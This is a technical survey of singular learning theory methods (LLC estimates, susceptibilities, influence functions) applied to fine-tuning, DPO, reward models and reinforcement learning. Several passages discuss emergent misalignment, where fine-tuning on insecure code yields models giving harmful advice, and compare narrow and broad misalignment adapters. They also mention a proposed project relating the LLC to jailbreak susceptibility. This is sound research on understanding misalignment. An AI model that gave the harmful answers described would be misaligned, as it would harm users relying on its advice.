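In the second, more demanding experiment, small transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correct or incorrect. The training data were consistent with both a nesting rule, which checks that the parentheses are properly nested, and a counting rule, which only checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Strings that distinguish the rules, such as "))((", appeared only in the test. A test score near 1 means the model learned the nesting rule, and a score near 0 means it learned the counting rule.

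The researchers measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models to find examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. They then generated more examples of each type, added them to the training data and trained 100 new models on each version:

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | baseline | 0.310 |
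| More "almost nested" strings | raise the LLC of the nesting solution | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | raise the LLC of the counting solution | fell for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

Both datasets moved the test score in the intended direction, but only the first changed the LLC as predicted. The second made the nesting solution simpler instead of making the counting solution more complex. *Patterning* suggests that this discrepancy may come from using a first-order formula for a change that was not small.

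In both experiments, the researchers changed the data at the start of training rather than intervening on a pretrained model. New networks can develop towards one solution or another, but a fine-tuning run begins with circuits already in place, and changing them could require passing through weights with higher loss. The results therefore do not show that the same method can steer fine-tuning.

Working backwards also magnifies errors. The pseudo-inverse multiplies the component along a direction with a singular value (response strength) of 0.01 by 1/0.01 = 100. If that strength is wrongly estimated as 0.005, the factor doubles to 200. Elliott and Murfet recommend a regularised inverse that limits the influence of weak directions, although this means not fully pursuing changes along them.

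### The influence of single examples

The observable doesn't have to belong to a component. If φ is the loss on a test response and the shift gives more weight to one training example, the result is a Bayesian influence function. Elliott and Murfet give the effect of the example's weight on the average test loss as

−β · Cov(ℓ_test, ℓ_train)

The factor is β instead of nβ because each of the n examples has weight 1/n in the average loss. A positive covariance means extra weight on the training example would lower the test loss and so make the test response more likely.

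Classical influence functions can be used to study a similar question, using the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This inverse doesn't exist if the loss is exactly flat in some direction, but the covariance used to compute susceptibilities still does. Where the loss is approximately quadratic and curves upwards in every direction, the two methods agree to leading order.

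Both give more weight to flatter directions, because the weights can move further along them. The distance penalty γ limits this effect, since the variance of the local posterior along a direction with curvature k is 1/(nβk + γ). At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, directions with curvatures well below 10 all have about the same variance. Changing γ can therefore change which training examples appear most influential.

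A study of emergent misalignment could use pieces of insecure code as the training examples and harmful answers to everyday questions as the test responses. Bayesian influence functions might then identify which code examples do most to promote the harmful answers. A single chain over all the trainable weights would cover every pair of training example and test response, so the study would not need a separate chain for each component.

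How well this works on fine-tuned or instruction-tuned language models is an open question. The same is true of component susceptibilities, which the studies above measured only in models trained from scratch.

### A fine-tuning set is a large shift

Fine-tuning usually replaces the pretraining data completely, which corresponds to h = 1. The susceptibility is only the slope of the response at h = 0. Whether that slope is useful at larger h depends on how much ΔL varies between draws.

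In the earlier example, extrapolating to h = 1 works quite well. If the local posterior consisted of just those four equally likely settings, the formula would predict an average φ of 0.198 and the exact value would be 0.200. Now suppose the new data differ more, so that the values of ΔL are ten times as large:

| Share h of new data | nβh × standard deviation of ΔL | First-order prediction of average φ | Exact average φ |
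|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.093 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 4.7 | −0.275 | 0.105 |

The last prediction is impossible because φ is at least 0.1 in every draw. The second column gives a rough test that requires no extra sampling. A first-order prediction is doubtful when the number in that column is near or above 1. Exactly reweighting the old draws does not solve the problem in a real network. At h = 1 in this example, a single draw already carries 95% of the weight, so an accurate estimate would need new draws from the shifted posterior.

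*Structural Inference* used mixtures with only 10% new data, partly because the checkpoint may be far from a minimum of the loss on very different data. Computing the covariance with a smaller share of new data can't test whether the response is linear, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on the original and new data. Reducing the share of new data tenfold therefore divides the susceptibility by ten whether or not the response is linear.

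The formula also describes the local posterior around the old checkpoint, whereas fine-tuning moves the weights to a new one. Even an exact calculation of the shifted posterior could fail to predict the result of training, because the distance penalty keeps the sampler near the old weights and gradient descent has no such penalty.

Using later checkpoints brings back the slope problem. Suppose that, on the earlier parabola with curvature 10, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, ΔL increases by 1 for each unit of the weight. At the minimum, φ rises equally on both sides, so its covariance with ΔL is zero. At a checkpoint with a slope of 2, the penalty keeps the sampler from moving all the way to the minimum, and χ = −0.0017. The susceptibility would fall to zero as training approached the minimum, even though the loss surface and the data shift had stayed the same.

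First-order predictions are better suited to questions about smaller changes. For example, at a converged fine-tuned checkpoint, a researcher could start from the fine-tuning loss and predict the effect of adding 1% general text or insecure code.

### Testing the prediction with mixtures

A series of mixtures between pretraining text and the fine-tuning set could show where the first-order prediction fails. Shares of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% would cover both the small shifts that the theory describes and the full change that developers make. The test has three parts:

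1. Sample the local posterior at the pretrained checkpoint and use the covariance to predict the average of φ for every mixture.
2. Sample again for each mixture, with the distance penalty still centred on the pretrained weights. A difference from the prediction shows that the response is not linear, once it exceeds the sampling error.
3. Fine-tune on each mixture and measure φ around the resulting checkpoint, using the same evaluation examples and the pretrained checkpoint's loss as the reference. Agreement in the second part but not here would point to the difference between the local posterior and real training.

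The training runs need to be long enough to approach convergence. If every run lasts 43 steps, the one with 1% fine-tuning data uses a hundredth as many fine-tuning examples as the full run, so a small response could result from too little training. A run on pretraining text alone would show how much φ changes when training restarts without new data.

With several components, a researcher can also test whether the formula predicts which ones respond most. It might do so even at shares where it gets the sizes of the responses wrong. The comparison should use each component's own change in φ, predicted and measured in the same way, because standardising susceptibilities discards their sizes.

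The cost limits how many checkpoints such a test can include. *Structural Inference* reports spending about $2,000 on one checkpoint of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and $5,000 on one of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, using all 384 attention heads in each. At $5,000 each, the 13 checkpoints of the earlier protocol would cost $65,000. Preliminary work suggests that a subset of the heads may be enough, which would reduce the cost considerably.

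### What changes with adapters

If a head's weights are frozen in an adapter run, a susceptibility calculated by varying those weights describes a response that cannot occur in that run. The head can still behave differently after fine-tuning, because adapters in earlier layers change its input.

Treating each adapter as a component is a better match. For each adapter, φ is the rise in loss when only that adapter moves, while the second chain moves all the adapters together. The result describes which adapted matrices would respond to a data shift, given the rank limit and the choice of layers, but not how the model would respond if the developer trained every weight.

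The starting point matters too. While B is zero, the adapter can respond to first order only through B.

The split between A and B affects the estimate, as it does for the LLC. Suppose again that the adapter has single numbers a and b, with loss (ba − 1)²/2, nβ = 30 and γ = 300. Let φ = ba, and let the data shift add c·ba to the loss, where c is a small constant. To leading order, the predicted response is −0.17c when a = b = 1, but −0.91c when a = 10 and b = 0.1. The second adapter appears more than five times as responsive unless the researcher rebalances the factors before sampling.

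## Does supervised fine-tuning make a model more or less complex?

A limited search as of December 2026 found no study that tracked λ̂ through supervised fine-tuning of a language model, with or without adapters. There could be one in a thesis, workshop paper or forum post.

In the 2026 student project *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, Estan Ruiz proposes fine-tuning base models with different safety techniques and tracking the LLC during training. The project would then test whether changes in the LLC are related to how easily jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) work on the model. It has no results yet.

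The closest existing measurement is the RoBERTa experiment by Ferry and colleagues. They sampled each adapter only after fitting it, so there is no earlier value to compare with. The final values are also probably too low, because all of them were below half the rank of the Fisher information matrix. The rank here is the number of independent changes to A and B that affect the output to first order. In theory, each of these changes contributes at least 1/2 to λ, so the estimates must have missed some that affect the output only weakly.

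### Why complexity might rise

Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, which usually constrains weights that were previously free. For example, when an idle hidden unit starts to do something useful, the data begin to constrain its weights. λ̂ tended to rise as the Pythia models learned during pretraining, which gives some support to this argument.

However, fine-tuning may require little new structure. A model that can already write insecure code may only have to change the situations in which it does so. Adapters also exaggerate the effect, because an adapter's λ can nearly double as its update grows from zero, whatever the task.

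### Why it might fall

The loss on a narrow dataset depends on fewer of the model's abilities than the loss on a broad one. If the fine-tuning set contains only medical questions in English, many of the weights that handle French can change without affecting the loss on it. This was already true before fine-tuning, so a researcher can attribute a fall in the estimated learning coefficient to the training only if they measure it on the same dataset before and after.

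Forgetting could lower the LLC measured on a fixed dataset. Suppose a researcher estimates the LLC on French text by perturbing the model's weights and measuring how far its predictions move from those of the unperturbed checkpoint. If fine-tuning had destroyed the circuit for French, perturbing the weights that used to implement it would no longer change those predictions much, so the LLC would be lower.

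Forgetting need not destroy the circuit, though. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slow drift in the model's internal representations. One of its simplified models has a fixed encoder, which turns each context into a feature vector for the hidden cause h of the next token, and a trainable readout, which turns that vector into a score for every token. The vectors for different causes are orthogonal and have squared length κd, where d is their dimension. Let π_h be how often h occurs in the fine-tuning data, q_h the token frequencies that follow it there, and p_h the model's current probabilities. It follows from this set-up that one gradient step with learning rate η changes the scores for h by

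ηκd · π_h · (q_h − p_h)

If a token never follows h in the fine-tuning data, its entry in q_h is zero and its score drops at the first step, while the encoder is unchanged. In a behavioural test, the model would no longer produce the token, even though the feature that used to predict it is intact. If early forgetting in real models works like this, it frees few directions.

An estimate can also fall when no direction has become free. Suppose a single weight sets the score of one token relative to another. The curvature of the loss at the best weight is 0.25 if the two tokens appear equally often in the data, but 0.0099 if one of them appears 99% of the time. λ is 1/2 in both cases, but with the Pythia settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 300), λ̂ is about 0.012 in the first and 0.0005 in the second.

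Fine-tuning can make predictions much more certain. In the adapter runs of *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), the effective number of candidate next tokens fell from 9.9 to 1.1 at a learning rate of 0.0002. This number describes the model's outputs and is not an LLC, but a fall in λ̂ on the same data could reflect only greater certainty.

### Why the change might be too small to measure

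Fine-tuning data contain far less information than a large model's weights can store. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares a terabit of weights with a gigabit or megabit of training data. LoRA updates also tend to be simpler than the adapter allows. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, report that the updates' stable rank is often much lower than their nominal rank. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A rank-8 update with one singular value of 1 and seven of 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.07.

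A small dataset does not guarantee a small change in λ. In the free-energy formula, a more complex solution has lower free energy if its total gain in fit exceeds the increase in λ times log n. If a million tokens count as separate samples and the loss falls by 0.5 per token, the gain is 500,000 and log n is 13.8, so λ could increase by up to about 36,000 and the more complex solution would still have lower free energy.

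The noise in the estimates is a more practical obstacle. Suppose fine-tuning raises λ̂ for the whole model by 2, and repeated estimates at one checkpoint have a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent, it takes 32 estimates at each of two checkpoints for the change to equal two standard errors. At 3.5 hours per estimate for the largest Pythia model, those 64 estimates would take 224 hours. Using the same sampling noise at both checkpoints, or using a refined LLC, might reduce the problem. Otherwise, a flat curve is weak evidence that λ has not changed.

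### How much data a more complex solution needs

The free-energy formula shows when a Bayesian learner would accept extra complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another and a λ that is 50 higher. It is preferred when

0.01n > 50 log n

which happens beyond about 54,500 samples. A larger advantage in fit lowers this threshold quickly:

| Reduction in loss per sample | Increase in λ | Samples needed |
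|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | about 54,500 |
| 0.1 | 50 | about 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 50 | about 650 |

With the 5,400 insecure-code examples that Schreiber and Goldstein used, reducing the loss by 0.01 per example would improve the fit by 54, but the complexity penalty would be about 430, so the trade-off would favor the simpler solution. If the reduction were 0.01 per token and each response had 300 tokens, the fit would improve by 16,200, which would strongly favor the more complex solution. Researchers who make claims about this trade-off therefore need to state whether the loss is per token or per response.

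The formula describes a Bayesian learner. The result of gradient-based training also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and whether training can reach each solution without first raising the loss. Ten passes through the same 5,400 examples move the weights further than one pass, but n is 5,400 in both cases.

The leading terms also leave out the prior, which could favour weights close to the pretrained model. A fixed prior's contribution does not grow with n, but it may matter with only a few thousand examples. For these reasons, the formula cannot predict whether a particular fine-tuning run will raise or lower λ.

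### Does a simpler pretrained model fine-tune better?

Complexity before fine-tuning is a separate question, and it has more evidence. Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose choosing the checkpoint with the lowest free energy on the downstream task, meaning the task the model will be fine-tuned for. With m fine-tuning examples, the leading terms are

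m·K₁ + λ₁ log m

where K₁ is the lowest downstream loss near the checkpoint and λ₁ is the learning coefficient on the downstream data. A low value means that many nearby weight settings do well on the new task.

A developer may not know the new task during pretraining, so Munn and Wei derive a bound that uses the pretraining data instead. If K₀ and λ₀ are the corresponding pretraining quantities,

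K₁ + λ₁ (log m)/m ≤ M·K₀ + D + λ₀ (log m)/m

Here M is the largest factor by which any example is more probable in the new data than in the pretraining data, and D is a constant that depends only on the two data distributions. All losses are measured relative to perfect prediction. The bound is uninformative if M is infinite, for example if pretraining covered only horses and the new task is about cars.

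According to this criterion, a checkpoint with a higher pretraining loss can still be the better starting point if it is simple enough. This happens when

m / log m < (1/M) · (reduction in λ) / (increase in loss)

If the simpler of two checkpoints has a λ that is 50 lower and a pretraining loss that is 0.01 higher, the criterion favours it up to about 54,500 fine-tuning examples when M = 1, but only up to about 4,200 when M = 10. The more the new data differ from the old, the more pretraining loss counts relative to simplicity.

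They tested the idea on image classifiers. They pretrained ResNet-18 networks on 64 classes of small photographs, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum. They then fine-tuned each network for 100 steps on 20 new classes, using a smaller learning rate for most of the network than for its new output layer. A second test used only 25 training images from five classes, and they averaged the accuracy over 100 such tasks. The correlations with accuracy after fine-tuning were:

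| Measurement on the pretrained network | 20 new classes | Five classes, 25 images |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Researchers have also used geometric complexity and neural collapse to predict how well a network transfers to new tasks. Networks with lower free energy did better in both tests, and free energy was the strongest predictor. Pretraining loss often ended at nearly the same value for different settings, so it could not distinguish the networks. Experiments with another architecture and another image dataset gave similar results.

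These correlations are more direct evidence for the benefit of low free energy, which combines loss and λ, than for the benefit of low λ. The settings that lowered free energy may also have helped fine-tuning in other ways. The bound assumes that λ is no higher on the new data than on the old, so it cannot be used to argue that fine-tuning lowers λ. Munn and Wei also acknowledge that their link between free energy and performance is rigorous only when the fine-tuning itself is Bayesian.

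*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) provides related evidence on how sensitive language models are to changes in their weights. It reports that fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate changes a model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) on general web text more if the model was pretrained for longer. Adding random noise to the weights has a similar effect. Past a certain point, extra pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse on general text and often on the fine-tuning task too. A better choice of learning rate can sometimes reduce the damage, but it somewhat lowers performance on the task.

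Curvature explains part of this sensitivity. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the pretraining loss at the pretrained weights, the quadratic approximation predicts that the pretraining loss will rise by

½ ΔᵀHΔ

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares this prediction with the observed loss after fine-tuning on code. The prediction is usually too high, so it serves as a rough upper bound. It is close to the observed loss at small fine-tuning learning rates, and the overestimate grows as the learning rate increases.

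Curvature and λ are different quantities, but curvature affects the estimate λ̂. With the Pythia settings, raising a direction's curvature from 1 to 100 multiplies its contribution to λ̂ by ten, although its true contribution to λ stays at 1/2. A rise in λ̂ during pretraining may therefore reflect growing curvature as well as a growing number of constrained directions.

### What happens to the model's activations

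Researchers have followed other kinds of complexity through fine-tuning itself. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied the activations at the last token of each text. They calculated the variance of the activations along each principal direction, converted the variances to shares p_i of the total, and defined the effective rank as

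exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

Li and colleagues measured checkpoints from the training of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. The effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. It fell during the next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answers are correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than the checkpoint it started from when each had 16 attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, the starting checkpoint solved more, which suggests that its answers were more varied. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

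Effective rank describes how activations vary across texts, whereas λ describes how far the weights can change without raising the loss. In a network without normalisation layers, stretching some directions of the activations and adjusting the next matrix to compensate would leave the outputs and λ the same, but the effective rank could fall from 4 to 1.2. High variance also does not show that a direction matters to performance. Removing the ten highest-variance directions from Pythia-1B left its accuracy on a science quiz almost unchanged (0.849 against 0.838), while keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.225.

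Another measure of activations is intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how the points are arranged. For example, points on a curved sheet have a local intrinsic dimension of 2, however many coordinates the surrounding space has. *Less is More* (2025) measured the local dimension of token embeddings, the vectors that a model computes for tokens in context. It fine-tuned RoBERTa base to fill in masked words in datasets such as collections of dialogues, then compared the base and fine-tuned models on held-out text. The local dimension fell systematically on the dataset used for fine-tuning, but not on others such as Wikipedia and Reddit.

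An earlier experiment found a change in the opposite direction. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) trained rank-64 adapters in the attention layers of Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Over 15 passes through the data, the intrinsic dimension of the hidden representations rose on both training and held-out questions, while held-out accuracy levelled off.

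The two results do not contradict each other, because they come from different models, training tasks and sets of activations. The trend could also differ between datasets within a single model, as *Less is More* found. Neither experiment perturbed the weights, so neither shows whether λ rose or fell.

### Narrow and broad misalignment

A comparison of adapters that produce misaligned models comes closer to measuring the LLC, because it involves perturbing the weights. Some adapters made a model give harmful advice only in a narrow field, while others made it broadly misaligned. Each adapter modified only layer 24 of a 48-layer model. When the researchers added random noise to the adapter weights, the broadly misaligned models lost less performance on the training task. The broad adapters also reached a given loss with smaller weights. Adapters spread across all the layers gave similar results.

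The average damage from small random noise is not enough to show that broad misalignment is the simpler solution, with a lower λ, because it depends on the total curvature, which a few steep directions can dominate. The damage also depends on the size of the adapter's weights. The narrow adapters needed larger weights for the same loss, so noise of a fixed absolute size could damage them more even if λ were the same. If broad misalignment did have a lower λ, that would fit the idea that training prefers simple solutions, and it would help to explain why narrow training data can produce broad misalignment.

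Efficiency also differs from low λ. If the two adapters fitted equally well, a Bayesian learner whose prior favours small weights would prefer the more efficient one. But the penalty λ log n grows with the amount of data n, while the prior's penalty for larger weights does not.

Single-layer adapters produced general misalignment most effectively when placed in the central layers. In layers 29 to 31, training could yield a narrow solution, but that solution performed poorly even on the narrow task. In a model with adapters in every layer, removing those in the first 12 and last 12 layers reduced misalignment by only about 25%. An LLC estimate for adapters in the outer layers could therefore miss most of what produces the misalignment.

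A more direct test would rebalance each adapter's factors and estimate λ for both kinds of adapter with the same data and settings. This would compare two ways of fine-tuning, but it still would not show whether either made the model more complex than it was before.

### Making the question specific

Whether fine-tuning makes a model more complex can be answered only for a specific dataset, set of weights and estimator. Measures of activations also need a specific dataset and definition. Among these measures, effective rank rose during the supervised stage of Tülu 3.1, and local intrinsic dimension fell on RoBERTa's fine-tuning data. The evidence on learning coefficients is limited to theory and estimates for fitted adapters, and no trend has been measured over a fine-tuning run.

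A researcher could use existing methods to settle the narrower question of whether λ̂ for a rank-8 adapter in layer 24, measured on held-out fine-tuning examples, rises more between steps 10 and 43 than it does in a control run on pretraining text. The slope at each checkpoint would have to be too small to create the trend.

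## Can preference training and reinforcement learning be measured in the same way?

Preference training and reinforcement learning replace the next-token loss with other objectives, and an LLC describes whichever objective the sampler uses. The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a negative log-likelihood, as the standard theory requires, although it often has no minimum. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead of fitting data, so extending the theory to it required a new theorem, which researchers have so far tested only in a small grid game.

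### DPO as a likelihood

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the goal is a language model π that gets a high reward r but stays close to a reference model π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) writes the objective as the expected reward minus a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference. Papers on direct preference optimization (DPO) usually call this coefficient β, but here it is α because β already stands for the inverse temperature.

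The best possible model gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/α). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. Let Δ₊ be the change in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference model, and Δ₋ the change in the rejected response's. The DPO loss on one pair is then

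−log σ( α(Δ₊ − Δ₋) )

The DPO loss is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the observed judgement, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes the objective in the same form. The volume law, the estimator and the free-energy formula therefore also apply to DPO, except that n is the number of preference pairs instead of tokens.

A single judgement contains little information. A model that gives both responses even odds has a loss of 0.693 per pair, so better predictions can lower it by at most that much. With 74,508 pairs, the total gain in fit is at most about 51,600. The free-energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner would accept an increase in λ of at most about 4,600 for that gain.

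The sampler's settings also need to change. For a checkpoint with a loss of 0.371 and nβ = 30, λ̂ can exceed about 10 only if the sampled weights have an average loss above log 2 ≈ 0.693, the loss at even odds. The coefficient α also affects the estimate. For the same value of α(Δ₊ − Δ₋), the curvature of the loss with respect to Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 25 times larger at α = 0.5 than at α = 0.1, so two runs with different values of α can have the same λ but different estimates.

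### What the DPO loss cannot detect

The loss depends only on the difference Δ₊ − Δ₋. With α = 0.1, two very different models can have the same loss (log-probabilities here are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm):

| Model | Δ₊ | Δ₋ | Δ₊ − Δ₋ | DPO loss | Next-token loss on the whole chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | baseline |
| A | +8 | 0 | 8 | 0.371 | 8 lower |
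| B | −5 | −13 | 8 | 0.371 | 5 higher |

Model A is about 3,000 times as likely as the reference to write the chosen response, and Model B is about 1/150 as likely. The probability that Model B lost has gone to some other response, and the DPO loss does not depend on which one.

A synthetic experiment in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) produced a result like model B's. The researchers pretrained a model on sequences from several random generators, then used DPO to favour one generator over the others. DPO also lowered the probability of the favoured generator's sequences.

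Training against a rejected response can also make unrelated responses less likely. Once the chosen and rejected responses have diverged, DPO only pushes down on the tokens of the rejected one. Suppose three tokens at one position have probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and the rejected response contains the least likely. A gradient step of size 1 on the scores changes the probabilities to about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token's probability falls by about half, even though no preference judgement involved that token.

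These directions lower the LLC because a weight change that raises or lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount contributes nothing to λ under the DPO loss, just as raising u and lowering v by the same amount contributes nothing when the loss is (u + v)². The same weight change can greatly affect the next-token loss on the chosen response. λ̂ could therefore fall between the supervised stage and the DPO stage entirely because the loss changed. To compare the two stages, a researcher needs to use the same loss for both, and could report estimates under the DPO loss and the next-token loss side by side.

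### Preferences that are perfectly separable

Statisticians call preference data separable if a model can widen the gap Δ₊ − Δ₋ on every training pair at once. The loss then keeps falling toward zero as the gaps grow, but never reaches a minimum at any finite gap, so there is no true LLC to estimate.

If one response always wins, the KL penalty from which DPO is derived does not keep the gap Δ₊ − Δ₋ finite, because the Bradley–Terry model then requires an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs a penalty of any finite strength. The gap is finite when judgements disagree. If 10% of the judgements on the same two responses go the other way, the loss is lowest when α(Δ₊ − Δ₋) = log 9, which is a gap of about 22 nats at α = 0.1.

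Real preference datasets rarely repeat a pair many times, so a large model may be able to fit every label, including the wrong ones. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO tends to overfit noisy data, and that practitioners therefore usually restrict it to carefully cleaned datasets. Cleaning removes contradictory judgements, which makes the data more likely to be separable.

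Early stopping leaves the weights finite, but the checkpoint is then on a slope. Take a model with a single weight u = α(Δ₊ − Δ₋) and judgements that always agree. With the Pythia settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 300), the estimator gives approximately:

| Value of u when training stops | Loss | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.049 | −0.004 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

The estimate rises towards zero because the surface flattens, and it never approaches the 1/2 that a constrained weight would contribute. In a real DPO run, part of the trend in λ̂ could likewise reflect only the model's growing confidence.

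Weight decay adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss, which produces a finite minimum but creates a different problem. If the sampler's loss includes that term, every direction gains curvature, even those that change no output, and λ normally becomes d/2 whatever the data. If the sampler's loss omits the term, the gradient at the checkpoint is again nonzero. An explicit penalty on changes in the model's outputs avoids both problems, because it doesn't penalize weight changes that leave the outputs alone. Held-out pairs can also help. The model ranks some of them wrongly, so excessive confidence raises the loss, although training may not have stopped at the minimum of the held-out loss.

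### Susceptibilities in a 9-billion-parameter reward model

*Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, reports the closest direct measurement on a preference-trained language model, though it estimates only susceptibilities, not LLCs. The researchers started from Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model, and trained it as a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers, and the researchers wanted to reduce this bias by reweighting the existing training pairs.

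They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. In its Easy split, the correct answer is longer or more formatted. In the Normal split the styles match, and in the Hard split the incorrect answer is longer or more formatted. The researchers sampled parameters around those of the trained reward model and calculated how giving more weight to each of the 74,508 training pairs would change the average loss on each split. They then used the pseudo-inverse to find weights for the pairs that would raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, and retrained the model. About 5% of these weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

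Average accuracy over five training runs changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The large changes went in the intended direction, but Normal accuracy fell slightly even though the target was a lower loss there. The effect also varied by subject, with Hard accuracy rising by 36 points on chat but only 0.3 on code.

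The calculated weights measured more than length. Their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23, and reweighting by length alone performed far worse. The weights also transferred without recalculation to the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and partly to Llama 3.1 8B. As a severe side effect, Easy accuracy fell by 44 points on safety prompts that the model should answer. An ablation confirmed that a small class of training pairs caused most of this drop.

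This is good evidence that susceptibilities can identify influential preference pairs in a large model. It is weaker evidence about whether the first-order formula is accurate. The researchers chose the target and the strength of the reweighting by trial, and they acknowledge that this strength may be outside the linear range. The target and the main test also both came from RM-Bench, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

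Truncation had made the two responses identical in 2,504 of the original pairs. The loss on such a pair is 0.693 whatever the weights are, so these pairs all had the same susceptibilities, and the researchers removed them.

### Regret in place of loss

A reward model is still trained on labelled data. In reinforcement learning proper, an agent acts and receives rewards, and there are no correct answers whose probability a loss could measure. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace the loss with regret:

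G(w) = R_max − R(w)

Here R(w) is the expected return (the total reward in an episode, with later rewards discounted) of the policy with weights w, and R_max is the highest expected return any weights achieve. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−nβG_n(w)), where G_n estimates the regret from n episodes. Earlier versions of the policy may have generated those episodes, so the estimate weights each episode by how much more or less likely it is under w than under the policy that generated it.

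They prove that, near a local minimum of the regret, this posterior behaves like the ordinary one. The free energy of a small region is nG + λ log n to leading order, where λ is the volume exponent for weights whose regret is close to the minimum. The average regret of weights drawn from the posterior exceeds the minimum by about λ/(nβ), provided that β tends to zero and nβ tends to infinity. The usual estimator therefore works with regret in place of loss. As in the ordinary case, the posterior can favour a simpler policy with more regret when there are few episodes.

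The theorem assumes that no episode's return can exceed the best policy's expected return from the same starting state. This holds if the environment is deterministic and some setting of the weights gives an optimal policy. It fails in most games of chance. For example, if the best bet pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, its expected return is 0.5, and every win exceeds that.

Some local minima, such as a mediocre strategy on which training stalls, have more regret than the best policy. For these, the formula that uses estimated regret also requires the variance of the estimate to shrink as the regret approaches its local minimum, and researchers must verify this separately. The version that uses the exact regret does not have this requirement. Neither version proves that gradient-based reinforcement learning follows the posterior, so the researchers treated that as a hypothesis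 to test.

### The gridworld experiment

The test used an open 11 by 11 grid in which a mouse looks for cheese. Reaching the cheese after T steps earns 0.98^(T−1), so the return is at most 1. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random position in the rest. The policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers, and the researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. The game has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

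Training typically went through three phases. The researchers estimated the LLC at six checkpoints per phase in each of 25 runs, using five chains of 6,000 steps with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200:

| Phase | Policy | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation | Implied rise in regret, λ̂/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 | 0.03 |
| 2 | To the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 | 0.13 |
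| 3 | To the cheese by a shortest path | 328.7 | 85.2 | 0.33 |

At each transition the regret dropped quickly and λ̂ rose quickly. The theory predicts this pattern, which Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases", if training resembles Bayesian learning. The order of the phases is clear, but the λ̂ values should be interpreted with caution. In phase 3, the sampled policies lost on average about a third of the maximum return, so the sampler was not staying among near-optimal policies.

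In every run, λ̂ fell gradually during phase 3 while the policy and the regret hardly changed. The main results include no sudden change in λ̂ between solutions with equal regret.

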